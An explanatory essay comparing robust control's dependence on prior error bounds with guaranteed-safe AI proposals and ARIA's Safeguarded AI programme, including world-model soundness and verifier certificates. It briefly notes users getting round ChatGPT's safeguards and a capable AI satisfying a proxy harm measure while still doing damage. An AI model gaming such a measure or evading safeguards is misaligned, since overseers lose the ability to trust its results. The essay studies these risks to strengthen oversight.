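# Robust Control's Dependence on Prior Error Bounds and What It Means for Guaranteed-Safe AI

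## How a robust control guarantee depends on an error bound fixed in advance

Robust control is a branch of engineering that designs automatic controllers to keep working when the mathematical model behind the design is partly wrong. Its central theorems guarantee that a given controller will stabilize every system within a stated distance of the model, meaning that the system settles after a disturbance instead of swinging ever more widely. Guaranteed-safe AI, a family of proposals to deploy AI systems only with a quantitative safety proof relative to a mathematical model of the world, relies on much the same form of argument. The theorem does not supply the stated distance, so anyone judging such a proof needs to know where it came from.

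A feedback controller measures what a system is doing, compares that with what the operator wants, and computes a correction from the difference. Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum (1990), in *Feedback Control Theory*, give the example of the Keck telescope in Hawaii, whose ten-metre mirror has 36 hexagonal segments. Sensors in the gaps measure how far neighbouring segments have slipped out of line, and three pistons behind each segment push it back. Wind, temperature and the changing pull of gravity disturb the mirror, and feedback can correct for them without anyone predicting each disturbance.

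Feedback can also do harm. If a correction arrives late or is too strong, the output overshoots, the next correction overshoots the other way, and the swings grow. Whether this happens depends on details of the physical system (the "plant") that the model may have wrong.

Robust control grew out of disappointment with linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, which many theorists favoured in the 1970s. LQG computes the controller with the lowest average penalty, assuming that the model is exact and the disturbances are random noise of known strength. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, recall a design study in which an LQG controller made a simulated Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in moderately rough seas. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, showed that such controllers have no guaranteed tolerance of model error. In his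 counterexample, with the design weights all set to 1, an actuator about 6% stronger than modelled makes the loop unstable, and other weights shrink the tolerance towards zero.

Three years later, Zames (1981), in *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity*, described the plant as any member of a "ball" of possible plants around a nominal one, and proved that uncertainty about the plant reduces what feedback can achieve. Doyle and Stein (1981), in *Multivariable feedback design*, extended the treatment of uncertainty from systems with one input and one output to systems with many. According to Safonov and Fan, the older theories had guaranteed good controllers "provided that one began with a sufficiently accurate plant model". Robust control also requires a sufficiently accurate model, but it specifies the required accuracy numerically.

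### The set and the test

A robust design starts from a nominal model, the single best mathematical description of the plant. Around it the engineer draws an uncertainty set: all the models that the real plant might turn out to be. Some of the doubt concerns numbers inside the model, such as a mass known only to within a few per cent. The rest concerns what Caltech's *Robust Performance*, a textbook chapter, calls unmodelled dynamics, behaviour that the model leaves out altogether. A common way to cover both is the multiplicative form:

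G = G0(1 + WΔ), with Δ of size at most 1.

G0 is the nominal model, a transfer function that gives the factor by which the plant scales a sinusoidal input at each frequency ω and the amount by which it shifts the wave in time. G is the real plant. W is the error bound, which usually grows with frequency because models tend to describe slow behaviour well and fast behaviour badly. If W has size 0.3 at some frequency, the real response there may differ from the nominal one by up to 30%. Δ (delta) represents what the engineer does not know, which is how much of that allowance the real error uses and in which direction. It can be any stable transfer function whose size never exceeds 1.

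Two more symbols complete the test. L is the nominal loop, the model multiplied by the controller, and gives the change in a signal after one trip around the feedback path. T = L/(1 + L) is the response of the whole closed loop to a command. Where T is close to 1 the output follows the command, and where T is close to 0 it hardly reacts. Suppose the nominal loop is stable. Then Doyle and colleagues prove that the controller stabilises every plant in the set if and only if

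the peak of |W·T| over all frequencies is below 1.

The reason fits in a line of algebra. A feedback loop reaches the edge of instability when one plus its loop response equals zero at some frequency, because a wave then comes back from its trip exactly as it set out and sustains itself. For the real plant that quantity is

1 + (1 + WΔ)L = (1 + L)(1 + WΔT).

The factor 1 + L is never zero, because the nominal loop is stable. The other factor could be zero only if WΔT equalled −1, which is impossible while |W·T| stays below 1 and Δ is no larger than 1. So Δ can grow from zero to any permitted value without making the loop unstable. For the case where the peak of |W·T| reaches 1, Doyle and colleagues construct a permitted Δ that makes the second factor zero, so the controller fails to stabilize at least one plant in the set. The test is therefore exact for the set, but it doesn't establish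 whether the real plant belongs to it.

The result is therefore a conditional guarantee that the loop is stable if the real plant lies in the uncertainty set. The engineer has to justify the assumption that the plant lies in that set, because the proof does not establish it.

### An ignored delay

Suppose a controller sets a positioning device's speed per second to eight times the remaining position error. The nominal loop is L = 8/s, where s is the frequency variable of transfer functions and 1/s represents an integrator, which adds up its input over time, as position accumulates speed. The closed-loop response is T = 8/(s + 8), so with no other effects the error decays with a time constant of an eighth of a second.

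The model leaves out the delay from sensors and computers, which the engineer believes is at most 0.1 seconds in total. A delay of τ seconds shifts the phase of a wave at frequency ω by ωτ radians without changing its amplitude. This causes a relative error of |e^(−jωτ) − 1|, where j is the square root of −1, and that error never exceeds ωτ. For every delay up to 0.1 seconds, the error is therefore at most 0.1ω, so W = 0.1s is a valid bound.

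Multiplying the two sizes gives

|W·T| = 0.8ω / √(ω² + 64).

This is about 0.1 at 1 radian per second, 0.57 at 8, and just under 0.8 at 80. It rises towards 0.8 but never exceeds it. Because it stays below 1, the loop is stable for every delay from zero to 0.1 seconds.

The guarantee still holds with a different weight, but the margin shrinks. Doyle and colleagues use W = 0.21s/(0.1s + 1) to cover the same range of delays for a different plant. Their weight levels off at high frequency instead of growing indefinitely. In this example, it gives a peak of 0.93 near 9 radians per second. The apparent margin falls from 20% to 7% because the uncertainty set is defined differently, even though the plant and the delay are the same.

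This loop is simple enough that the delay at which it actually becomes unstable can be found by hand. A sine wave at 8 radians per second keeps its amplitude on a trip around the loop. The integrator makes it lag by a quarter of a cycle, and the loop becomes unstable when the delay τ adds another quarter. That happens when 8τ = π/2, at a delay of about 0.196 seconds.

| True delay | In the uncertainty set? | What the proof establishes | What the loop does |
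|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | Yes | Stability | Settles |
| 0.15 s | No | Nothing | Settles |
| 0.25 s | No | Nothing | Swings grow, doubling about every second |

In the last case an error of one millimetre would grow to a metre in roughly ten seconds, if the motor were strong enough to keep up. The proof is still correct. It establishes that a certain family of loops is stable, but this device is outside that family because its delay is longer than the assumed maximum of 0.1 seconds. That maximum came from a data sheet, a timing test or somebody's judgement, so checking the algebra would not have shown that it was wrong.

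A device outside the set does not necessarily fail, as in the middle row. A device with a delay of 0.15 seconds might run for years under a guarantee that never applied to it, so a good operating record is weak evidence that the bound was right.

### The bound goes in at the start

The calculation does not compare W with the real plant. The usual recipe, given by Schuster (2023) in *Multivariable Robust Control*, is to choose a nominal model and then find, at each frequency, the smallest radius that includes all the possible plants. In his example, the plant's gain, delay and time constant each lie between 2 and 3. The recipe turns those ranges into a weight, and it would produce the same weight if the true delay were 5. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, explicitly assume that the actual plant belongs to the uncertainty set, and their methods then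 guarantee a result for each member of that set.

Dividing 1 by the test's peak value gives the factor by which the whole set could grow before the certificate fails. Here that factor is 1/0.8, or 1.25, so the certificate would cover delays of up to 0.125 seconds. The factor is a useful measure of how much error the design tolerates, but it is not an estimate of the actual error, since it would be 1.25 whether the true delay were a millisecond or a minute.

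The guarantee also depends on conditions besides the numerical error bound. The multiplicative form requires the nominal model to include every way the plant can become unstable on its own. The models in Doyle and colleagues are also linear and unchanging over time, so their theorem, as stated, does not cover a delay that drifts during operation, even if it never exceeds 0.1 seconds.

Current research keeps the same starting point. *Robust stabilization of discrete-time linear systems requires nonlinear dynamic feedback* (2026) assumes that the unknown true system belongs to a given set, which represents "prior knowledge". Engineers can estimate a bound from experiments, though each method has its own assumptions. As Doyle and colleagues explain, no model can be guaranteed to cover everything the real plant could do. They write that a "leap of faith" will always remain for the engineer, though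 good technique can make it more manageable.

### What a larger bound costs

If a bound of 0.1 seconds on the delay might be too low, the designer can assume 0.2, but a larger bound reduces the bandwidth the test allows. For a loop L = k/s and a delay of at most τmax seconds, the peak of |W·T| is k·τmax, so k must stay below 1/τmax to pass the test. The gain k is also the bandwidth, the highest frequency (in radians per second) at which the output follows commands reasonably well. A bound of 0.1 seconds allows any bandwidth below 10, which is why the design at 8 passed. A bound of 0.2 seconds lowers the limit to 5, and a bound of 0.25 seconds, enough to cover the device that failed, lowers it to 4.

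The device would then be at most half as fast, and it would reject disturbances less well. The fraction of a disturbance that gets through the loop is S = 1 − T. For a slow disturbance at 1 radian per second, |S| is about 12% at a bandwidth of 8, 20% at 5 and 24% at 4. An engineer cannot make S and T both small at the same frequency, because they add up to 1. Rejecting disturbances requires T near 1, while tolerating model error requires |T| below 1/|W|. Where the model might be 100% wrong, |T| has to be below 1, and where it might be wrong by a factor of ten, the controller can act on the plant only weakly.

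Dahleh and colleagues work through an example in which robustness sacrifices more performance. A motor turns a flexible beam, which their nominal model treats as rigid. Their first controller brings the tip into position in about a third of a second, but the loop becomes unstable when they add the beam's bending to the model. They then return to the rigid model, choose an uncertainty set large enough to include the bending, and find a controller that passes the robustness test. The new loop is a thousand times slower and takes minutes to settle. The error bound alone does not require this much slowing. At the frequency where the beam bends most readily, the new T is several hundred times smaller than it needs to be to pass the test, so a faster controller would also have passed. A significant loss of speed was still unavoidable, because the first controller failed the test at every frequency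 from 3 to 70 radians per second.

Some of the lost performance comes from the shape of the error set, not from ignorance. With delays of up to 0.1 seconds, the positioning device would remain stable up to a bandwidth of 15.7, but the test certifies less than 10. The set that W describes includes every error of the permitted size, even changes in gain that no delay could cause, and the controller has to keep the device stable under those too. A more detailed description of the set can recover some of the performance, but it requires harder mathematics.

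If the bound is too large, there can be no controller that meets the guarantee. *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (2025) considers outside disturbances instead of model error, for systems that must keep their state and inputs within limits, and derives a size of disturbance set beyond which no robust control law exists. Ho, Le and colleagues observe in *Online Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems with Large Uncertainty* (2021) that existing robust methods handle only small uncertainty, so engineers must put significant effort into identifying the system before designing a controller. Their own method narrows down the model while the controller is running and accepts an arbitrarily large uncertainty set, but its guarantee permits a finite number of violations of the requirements, and the limit on that number grows with the size of the set. The initial set must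 still contain the true system.

An engineer who chooses the bound therefore has a reason to choose a small one, because a large bound yields a sluggish machine or no certificate at all. A small bound yields a fast machine, and its certificate looks the same as one based on an honest estimate of the error. A reader of the certificate should ask who set the bound and whether they set it before finding out which value the design could pass.

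### Possibilities without probabilities

The engineer in the delay example needed to know only that the delay stays within 0.1 seconds, not how probable each delay is within that limit. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty when there is a range of possibilities but no single probability distribution over it. Robust control handles this uncertainty by requiring the result to hold for every possibility in the range.

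In *Algorithms for Walking, Running, Swimming, Flying, and Manipulation*, Tedrake (2024) defends robust control against the charge of pessimism. He argues that the true distribution of conditions a machine will face can be very hard to model, and that a bound is often easier to state and use. For example, a drone can be certified not to crash as long as gusts stay below 35 miles per hour, without any statistics about the wind. He acknowledges that worst-case certificates often understate how well a system performs, and that designing for the worst case produces cautious controllers.

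A certificate for delays up to 0.1 seconds does not give the probability of a longer delay, so it cannot on its own support a claim such as "99.9% safe". It also does not distinguish between delays beyond the limit, even if 0.15 seconds would be harmless and 0.25 seconds ruinous. An operator can use a forecast to judge whether today's wind meets the condition in the drone's guarantee, but has no similar way to check a bound on unmodelled dynamics, because it concerns behaviour that nobody has written down.

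## What guaranteed-safe AI claims, and how its parts match those of robust control

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that developers of powerful AI systems should have to prove them safe relative to a mathematical model of the world. Like a robust control theorem, the guarantee would be conditional. The paper argues first from the limits of testing, which can find unsafe behaviour but cannot show that none remains. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A proof covers every situation the model describes, including those no tester thought to try.

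### Three components and three criteria

The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs would affect the world. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable and how probable unacceptable ones may be. A verifier produces or checks a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The AI system can remain a black box because the verifier has to approve its outputs before they take effect.

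Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed-safe system by three criteria:

1. The specification encodes the level of risk that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
2. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.
3. The world model covers every potential future effect that matters to the specification and, "if feasible", overapproximates those effects conservatively.

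A sound overapproximation is a model that includes every behaviour that can occur and may also include some that never do. The definition requires one only "if feasible", so a developer who models the relevant effects but cannot overapproximate them still meets the definition as written. The developer then has a proof about the model but no argument that the model covers everything that can happen in the real world.

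The second criterion covers guarantees of very different strength. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and count only the top three levels as strong. At Level 8, the verifier searches for failures and quantifies how much of the space it has yet to cover. At Level 9, it proves an upper limit on the probability of failure, and at Level 10 the proof is also short enough for people to read. Even at Level 9, a few hundred lines of human-written code can check the proof, so nobody has to trust whoever found it.

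In the formal version of the definition, a world model is a function

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)).

S contains the possible states of the world, A contains the system's actions, and O contains its observations. Δ stands for probability distributions and P for sets of them. So for each state and action, the model returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Suppose an AI system proposes a schedule for a power grid, and the model returns a range of blackout probabilities from 2 to 8 in 100,000. If the specification allows at most 10 in 100,000, the verifier checks the worst case, 8, and the schedule passes. If the range ran up to 12, the schedule would fail, however unlikely the upper end seemed.

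### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues place world models on a scale according to how much safety each kind would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the system |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people can test by checking whether it gives enough weight to models from the scientific literature |
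| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps machine-generated, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models that someone has formally verified as sound abstractions of the fundamental laws of physics |
| 5 | None. The specification has to hold in every possible world |

A developer can mix levels within one system, for instance by treating sensors more rigorously than the behaviour of people. The scale grades how people made and checked a model, not how wrong the model might be, so knowing that a world model is at Level 3 does not provide an error bound like W. Dalrymple and colleagues put hand-built models, such as those for aircraft controllers, at Level 4 or 5, but by their own definitions such a model belongs at Level 3 unless someone has proved that it follows from physical law.

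"Sound abstraction" has an exact meaning at Level 4. Let X be the states of the real system and f the rule by which it moves from one state to the next. Let A now be the coarser states that the model uses, g the model's own rule, and a the relation that links each real state to the model states describing it. The abstraction is sound if

f ; a ⪯ a ; g,

where the semicolon means "followed by" and ⪯ means roughly "allows nothing beyond". If the real system takes a step and someone then describes the result in the model's terms, the description must be among those that the model would have allowed from the same starting point.

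Suppose a machine's temperature can rise by at most 10 degrees a minute, and a model sorts temperatures into cool (below 30), warm (30 to 50) and hot (above 50). If the model rules out a warm machine becoming hot within a minute, it is unsound, because a machine at 45 degrees can reach 52. If it allows a warm machine to become cool, stay warm or become hot, it is sound for warm machines, although it also allows a machine at 35 degrees to become hot within a minute, which is impossible. The model can safely rule out a cool machine becoming hot within a minute, because the machine would still be below 40 degrees.

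### The parts side by side

| Robust control | Guaranteed-safe AI | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | The AI system's surroundings, often including people | Same role, much larger object |
| Controller | The AI system | Close |
| Nominal model | A single best world model | Optional, since the framework needs no central model |
| Uncertainty set | The set of distributions that the world model returns | Close |
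| Error bound W | The widths of those sets | No single number or curve |
| Stability or performance requirement | Safety specification | Loose where the specification concerns harm |
| Proof that the controller passes for the whole set | The verifier's certificate | Close |
| Premise that the plant lies in the set | Premise that the world model is sound | The same premise |

The uncertainty set corresponds to what computer scientists call nondeterminism. A nondeterministic model lists several possible behaviours without assigning probabilities to them, and the verifier has to establish safety for each. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend modelling people this way, by specifying a class of possible behaviours for each person and requiring safety for all of them. They doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, and point out that such a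 model would itself amount to artificial general intelligence.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) seeks a guarantee that, for every condition C in a family I, the probability of an unsafe course of events is at most p%. "For every C in I" corresponds to "for every Δ of size at most 1" in robust control. Dalrymple describes I as an infinite family of "plausible" conditions where the system will operate. Someone has to decide which conditions count as plausible, and the proof takes that decision as given.

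The error bound is harder to find in a world model than in a control design. A control engineer writes W as a curve, so a sceptic can point to one frequency and ask why the error there should stay below 30%. A large world model may have hundreds of parts, each with its own range of permitted behaviour. A sceptic has to examine each range, because one that is too narrow can make the whole model unsound.

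### Where the match is loose

The definition also accepts a probability distribution over world models in place of a set, in which case the guarantee limits the average risk across the models rather than the worst case. In the power grid example, the limit is 10 blackouts in 100,000. Suppose the developer gives 99% weight to a model in which the schedule never causes a blackout and 1% to a model in which it causes 500 in 100,000. The average is 5, so the schedule passes. If the verifier treated the two models as a set, the schedule would have to meet the limit in both, and it would fail because 500 is fifty times the limit. The guarantee also depends on the weights being right. If the second model deserved a weight of 3%, the average would be 15 and the schedule would fail even with averaging. The stability test in robust control has no weights, so it cannot go wrong in this way.

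The match is weaker still when the model is learned. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that many machine-learning methods are prone to being confidently wrong in novel situations. One remedy they discuss is to use Bayesian inference to derive a distribution over candidate theories from the data, with neural networks or sampling methods that approach the exact distribution as computing power grows. Even the exact distribution depends on the data and the candidates, so more computing power removes errors of calculation but not a mistake that all the candidates share. Robust control, by contrast, has a term, W, for error that the nominal model cannot express.

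Harm is harder to specify than stability. Stability concerns signals that are already in the control engineer's model, and two engineers will agree on whether a loop has settled. As a starting point for specifying harm, Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition under which an event harms someone if it leads to an outcome worse than some default level, and a different event would have led to a better one. They admit that using this definition in a complex world model would be a challenge, "to put it mildly". A developer would need a value for each outcome, a default to compare it with, and correct predictions of what would have happened after a different event. Developers can use an easier measure that usually goes along with harm, but a capable system may find ways to satisfy the measure while still doing damage. The guarantee therefore depends on two separate premises, that the world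 model is right and that the specification is right.

### Human auditors as the root of trust

The largest attempt to build such guarantees is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In the programme's first thesis, Dalrymple proposed that AI systems help write the world models, search for the proofs and train the controller. A simple, formally verified checker would reject any faulty proof, but it would not detect a mistake in the world model. Dalrymple therefore required teams of humans to audit the models, which would serve as the "root of trust" for the certification. In computer security, a root of trust is a component that all the others rely on but none of them checks.

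The thesis gives an example of a specification that auditors might face. In simplified form it is

P(someone suffers harm with the AI in control, and would not have if the AI had done nothing) < 10⁻⁴.

For the comparison, the world model simulates the same circumstances twice, once with the AI acting and once without. The limit of one in ten thousand is an example, and the formula doesn't specify the period it covers. If the limit applied separately to each day, it would allow about a 1 in 28 chance of harm over a year.

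A developer could pass this test with a world model that exaggerates every danger. If the model wrongly predicts that a patient would have died without the AI, the patient's death under the AI does not count against the AI. Overapproximation avoids this problem only because it keeps the true possibility in the set alongside the pessimistic ones, so the verifier must still account for it. Auditors also have less evidence than the formula suggests, because nobody can observe both what happened to a person and what would have happened to the same person otherwise.

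Dalrymple restricted the programme to areas where an audit had some chance of working. A suitable application needed a solid scientific consensus, phenomena measurable in enough detail, and behaviour not "swamped by sensitivity to initial conditions". Electricity grids and supply chains were among the candidates. Much of the confidence in the premise came from this choice of subject. The same is true in robust control, where the engineer usually knows a good deal about motors before defining an uncertainty set for one.

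### The objection that proofs concern only the model

Andrew Dickson, a critic of formal verification for AI safety, argues that its proofs will apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Dickson's example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but none that covered the physical landing or even a faulty transistor in the lander's computer.

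Nora Ammann, a contributor to the 2024 framework who now directs ARIA's programme, answers Dickson and others in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann accepts that the guarantees concern a model and that no model is a perfect copy of the world, but argues that a perfect copy is unnecessary. A model might include only the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. That claim can be true without giving the exact temperature, and it may be enough for the safety proof. In formal-methods terms, the model must be sound (every claim in it is true) but need not be complete (contain every truth).

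The reply is logically sound, as robust control shows. In the positioning example, the bound W does not describe any actual delay exactly, but the guarantee holds for every device within that bound.

But soundness is itself a claim about error. In the positioning example, algebra proves that every delay of up to 0.1 seconds lies inside the set, but not that a particular device has such a delay. Similarly, for the machine with three temperature bands, a verifier can prove that a cool machine never becomes hot within a minute, given that the temperature rises by at most 10 degrees. If the cooling fan fails and the temperature jumps by 25 degrees, a cool machine at 28 degrees reaches 53, so the model is unsound even though the proof is still valid.

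Formal verification at Level 4 still relies on an unproved premise, the laws of physics, although that premise is about as secure as any. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even a perfect model of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic. The answer also depends on facts about human cells, which people have to infer from data. Ammann's example of a successful simplification depends on an unproved assumption too. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation, using three extra springs to represent contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber. As Ammann points out, nobody has a certified error bound for the springs, so a designer would have to rely on monitoring and a backup controller.

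Dickson's objection therefore does not refute the approach, but it rightly places the burden of proof on its proponents. Dalrymple and colleagues reply to such objections that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is an advantage, since an auditor can challenge a written assumption. But writing an assumption down does not make it true, and it gives an auditor little help with assumptions that nobody thought to write down. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. Such a system would show that the world can be predicted well enough to act in it, but not that people could read the system's model or put a limit on its errors.

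The remaining dispute is about whether sound models can be tight enough to use. A model that allows everything to happen is sound, but the resulting guarantee is vacuous. One commenter on Ammann's reply, who had attended the workshop where the framework was drafted, called it "risible" to claim that sound and non-vacuous models are feasible. The commenter also complained that advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when defending feasibility and about advanced AI in general when defending importance. This complaint has some merit, since Ammann concedes that the approach does not suit chatbots, or problems that depend on what individual people do, and recommends it for electrical grids, supply chains and similar systems. The commenter argued less convincingly that monitoring a system for anomalies would be pointless if one really had a guarantee. A conditional guarantee needs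 monitoring because the proof assumes its premise rather than establishing it.

### Cheap proofs and ARIA's change of course

When the 2024 framework appeared, finding the proofs looked like a large part of the difficulty. Ammann's reply cited rapid progress on miniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematics problems, where scores had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. AI has since gone much further. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, in Understanding AI, reported that Alpöge found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

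Proof search is less of a bottleneck than it was, though this will not make all proofs about the physical world easy. A mathematical theorem needs only the axioms of mathematics as premises, but a certificate for a power grid also needs a description of the grid, and better proof search does not make that description more accurate. Ammann concludes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's second thesis, that as proof search scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

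When proofs are easy to produce, an auditor judging those assumptions can ask for a new proof with wider error bounds and learn how much larger the errors could be before the proof fails, as the factor of 1.25 showed for the positioning device. But a developer can use the same tools to try thousands of sets of assumptions and submit the one that passes. The failed attempts would not appear in the finished certificate, so an auditor needs a record of when the developer settled on the assumptions.

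ARIA changed its plans as AI improved. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams would work on applications of the programme's methods. That November, ARIA ended its search for a team to develop specialized machine learning for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, and that many of the abilities such a team would have developed now seemed likely to arrive anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work into tools for modelling and verification.

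The agency later dropped its planned second call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis behind the plan, which was that developers might not release high-risk models openly. The agency had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than giving the public a general-purpose chat interface. Ammann's May 2026 thesis adds that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified safeguards had become less likely.

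ARIA now puts cybersecurity first. In its call for proposals, it argued that AI is rapidly making software flaws easier to find and exploit, and that defenders have to secure every entry point while an attacker needs only one. It has since put £22 million into eight projects that will test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure.

ARIA's stated reasons concern the pace of AI and the prospects for international agreement. The agency doesn't cite a failed attempt to build a sound world model, and it says its conviction in the original vision is unchanged. The existing cyber-physical projects will run to completion, and Ammann plans to return to such systems as the tools mature. Still, dropping the second call removes one of the programme's main chances to find out whether people can write sound and useful models of a working grid or supply chain.

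The premise is easier to defend in software, because engineers wrote the code they are modelling and can give it directly to the verifier. But software proofs still depend on the premise. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, whose behaviour the proofs had assumed.

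## Getting an error bound from data, and what each method takes for granted

Every method of deriving an error bound from experiments on the real plant needs an assumption that the experiments can't establish. Dahleh and Tsitsiklis (1995), in *Fundamental Limitations and Capabilities of Robust Identification and Adaptive Control*, explain that finite data can't guarantee anything about the actual plant without an assumption about which plants are possible. Any finite record of inputs and outputs fits many different systems, some of which would behave quite differently in the next experiment.

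### Assuming a noise limit and a rate of decay

Conventional methods of fitting a model to data treat every mismatch as random noise, but a robust design needs a hard limit on the model's error, which worst-case identification provides. *Control oriented system identification* (Helmicki, Jacobson and Nett, 1991) assumes three numbers: a minimum rate at which the plant's response dies away, a maximum gain and a maximum noise level. The engineer then feeds in sine waves, measures the noisy response at each frequency and fits a transfer function to the measurements.

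Dahleh and Tsitsiklis describe a more general procedure, set-membership identification. The engineer starts with a set of plants considered possible, runs an experiment, and discards every plant that could not have produced the recorded output with noise inside the limit. The remaining plants form the uncertainty set. Dahleh and Tsitsiklis report that, as experiments grow longer, the smallest achievable width of this set is either twice the noise limit or, if the starting set is too broad, infinite, in which case no experiment will produce a bound.

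The error bound can depend heavily on the assumed decay rate. Suppose an engineer sends a unit pulse into a plant and records the output for ten steps, with noise of at most 0.01 in each reading. Each reading gives one value of the pulse response to within 0.01, so the errors over the ten steps add up to at most 0.1. The data don't cover later steps, so the engineer has to assume how fast the response decays. If the response at step k (counting from zero) is assumed to be at most 0.5^k, the unrecorded part adds at most 0.002, and the model's error is at most 0.102 at any frequency. If the assumed limit is 0.9^k instead, the unrecorded part could add 3.5, which raises the bound to about 3.6, or 35 times as large.

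Suppose the real response is 0.5^k plus a slow component that starts at 0.01 and shrinks by only 1% a step. The slow component never exceeds the noise limit, so the ten readings can be consistent with the assumption of rapid decay. Under a constant input of 1, the plant's output slowly rises to 3, but a model built from the readings predicts about 2.1. The error of 0.9 is nearly nine times the certified bound. The engineer could discover the error by holding the input constant for a few hundred steps and watching the output keep rising. Repeating the ten-step experiment might not reveal it, because a sensor that always reads 0.01 too high would produce almost the same numbers.

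Sometimes the data expose a false assumption. If no plant in the starting set could have produced the output, the uncertainty set is empty and at least one assumption is wrong, though the engineer doesn't know which. Chen, Nett and Fan (1992), in *Worst-case system identification in H∞*, devised a test of this kind for the decay, gain and noise limits. The abstract described it as a way to develop confidence that the prior information "is correct". The journal version, *Worst case system identification in H* (Chen, Nett and Fan, 1995), changed this to "is not invalid", which is the most such a test can show.

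### Asking whether any model in the set fits

An engineer who already has an uncertainty set can also check it against data. Smith and Doyle (1992), in *Model Validation*, ask whether some permitted model error Δ and some noise signal within its limit could together have produced the recorded output exactly. If no such pair exists, the model and its set are together inconsistent with the data. Kameshwar Poolla and colleagues extended the test in 1994 to signals sampled over time. The test is usually called model validation, but "model invalidation" is more accurate because, as Smith and Doyle write in calling the usual name misleading, "it is never possible to validate a model, only to invalidate it".

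The test itself assumes nothing about the physical system. Treating a set that has passed as one that contains the plant does require an assumption, because the set might fail an experiment that hasn't been run yet.

Whether the set passes also depends on the noise limit. Suppose the positioning device has a true delay of 0.25 seconds, long enough to make the loop unstable, but the bound W = 0.1s covers delays of only up to 0.1 seconds. In a test at 1 radian per second, the device's response differs from the nominal one by 25%. The bound allows 10% at that frequency, so noise has to account for the other 15%. If the engineer has allowed for noise of up to 20% of the signal, the set passes. At 4 radians per second, the mismatch is 96% and the bound allows 40%. The remaining 56% exceeds the noise limit, so the set fails. An engineer who tested the device only with slow movements would not discover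 that the bound is too small.

Choosing a smaller noise limit makes the test stricter, but the engineer has to justify that limit too. Smith and Doyle call dividing a mismatch between noise and model error a poorly posed problem. An engineer who has only the inputs and outputs can attribute all of the mismatch to either one. In practice, engineers run many experiments to try to separate the two.

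The test can also be run in reverse to find the smallest set that fits the data, which is appealing because a small bound allows a faster controller. Hühnerbein, Wehbeh and Kerrigan (2025), in *Optimistic vs Pessimistic Uncertainty Model Unfalsification*, call this the optimistic approach and prove that the smallest set never shrinks as data accumulate. Its size is therefore a lower limit on the uncertainty the engineer needs to allow for, and even after a thousand readings the next one may raise it. Their pessimistic approach is to find a set that covers every disturbance consistent with the data. This has a solution only if the model and data confine the disturbances to a bounded range, and it still assumes the model has the right form.

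A controller can also repeat the test while it operates. Leurent, Efimov and Maillard developed such a method in *Robust-Adaptive Control of Linear Systems*, with path planning for self-driving cars in mind. They assume linear dynamics with a known structure, unknown parameters within a known range, and disturbances within known limits. They use these assumptions and the data to calculate a region that contains the true parameters with a chosen probability. If a new observation falls outside the range that the region allows, the controller can reject the assumed structure and plan for the worst case among the other structures on its list.

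This guards against a wrong structure only if the candidates include a correct one, an assumption that machine-learning researchers call realizability. If every candidate is wrong, one of them can remain in use for as long as it fits the data.

### Assuming a limit on how rough a function is

Gaussian-process regression is a statistical method for fitting a curve to noisy measurements. At each point x it gives a best estimate μ(x) and a measure of spread σ(x), which is small near the measurements and large far from them. To turn these into an error bound for the unknown function f, researchers use results of the form

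|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β·σ(x), where β = B + a term for noise.

The bound holds at every point at once with a chosen probability, such as 99%, but B must be at least as large as the function's norm. The norm is larger for rougher functions, and the kernel, a formula for how strongly the function's values at two points are related, determines how to calculate it. Since B is one of the terms added to get β, an engineer who sets B to 2.5 when the norm is 10 makes β 7.5 too small and may get a band far too narrow to contain the function.

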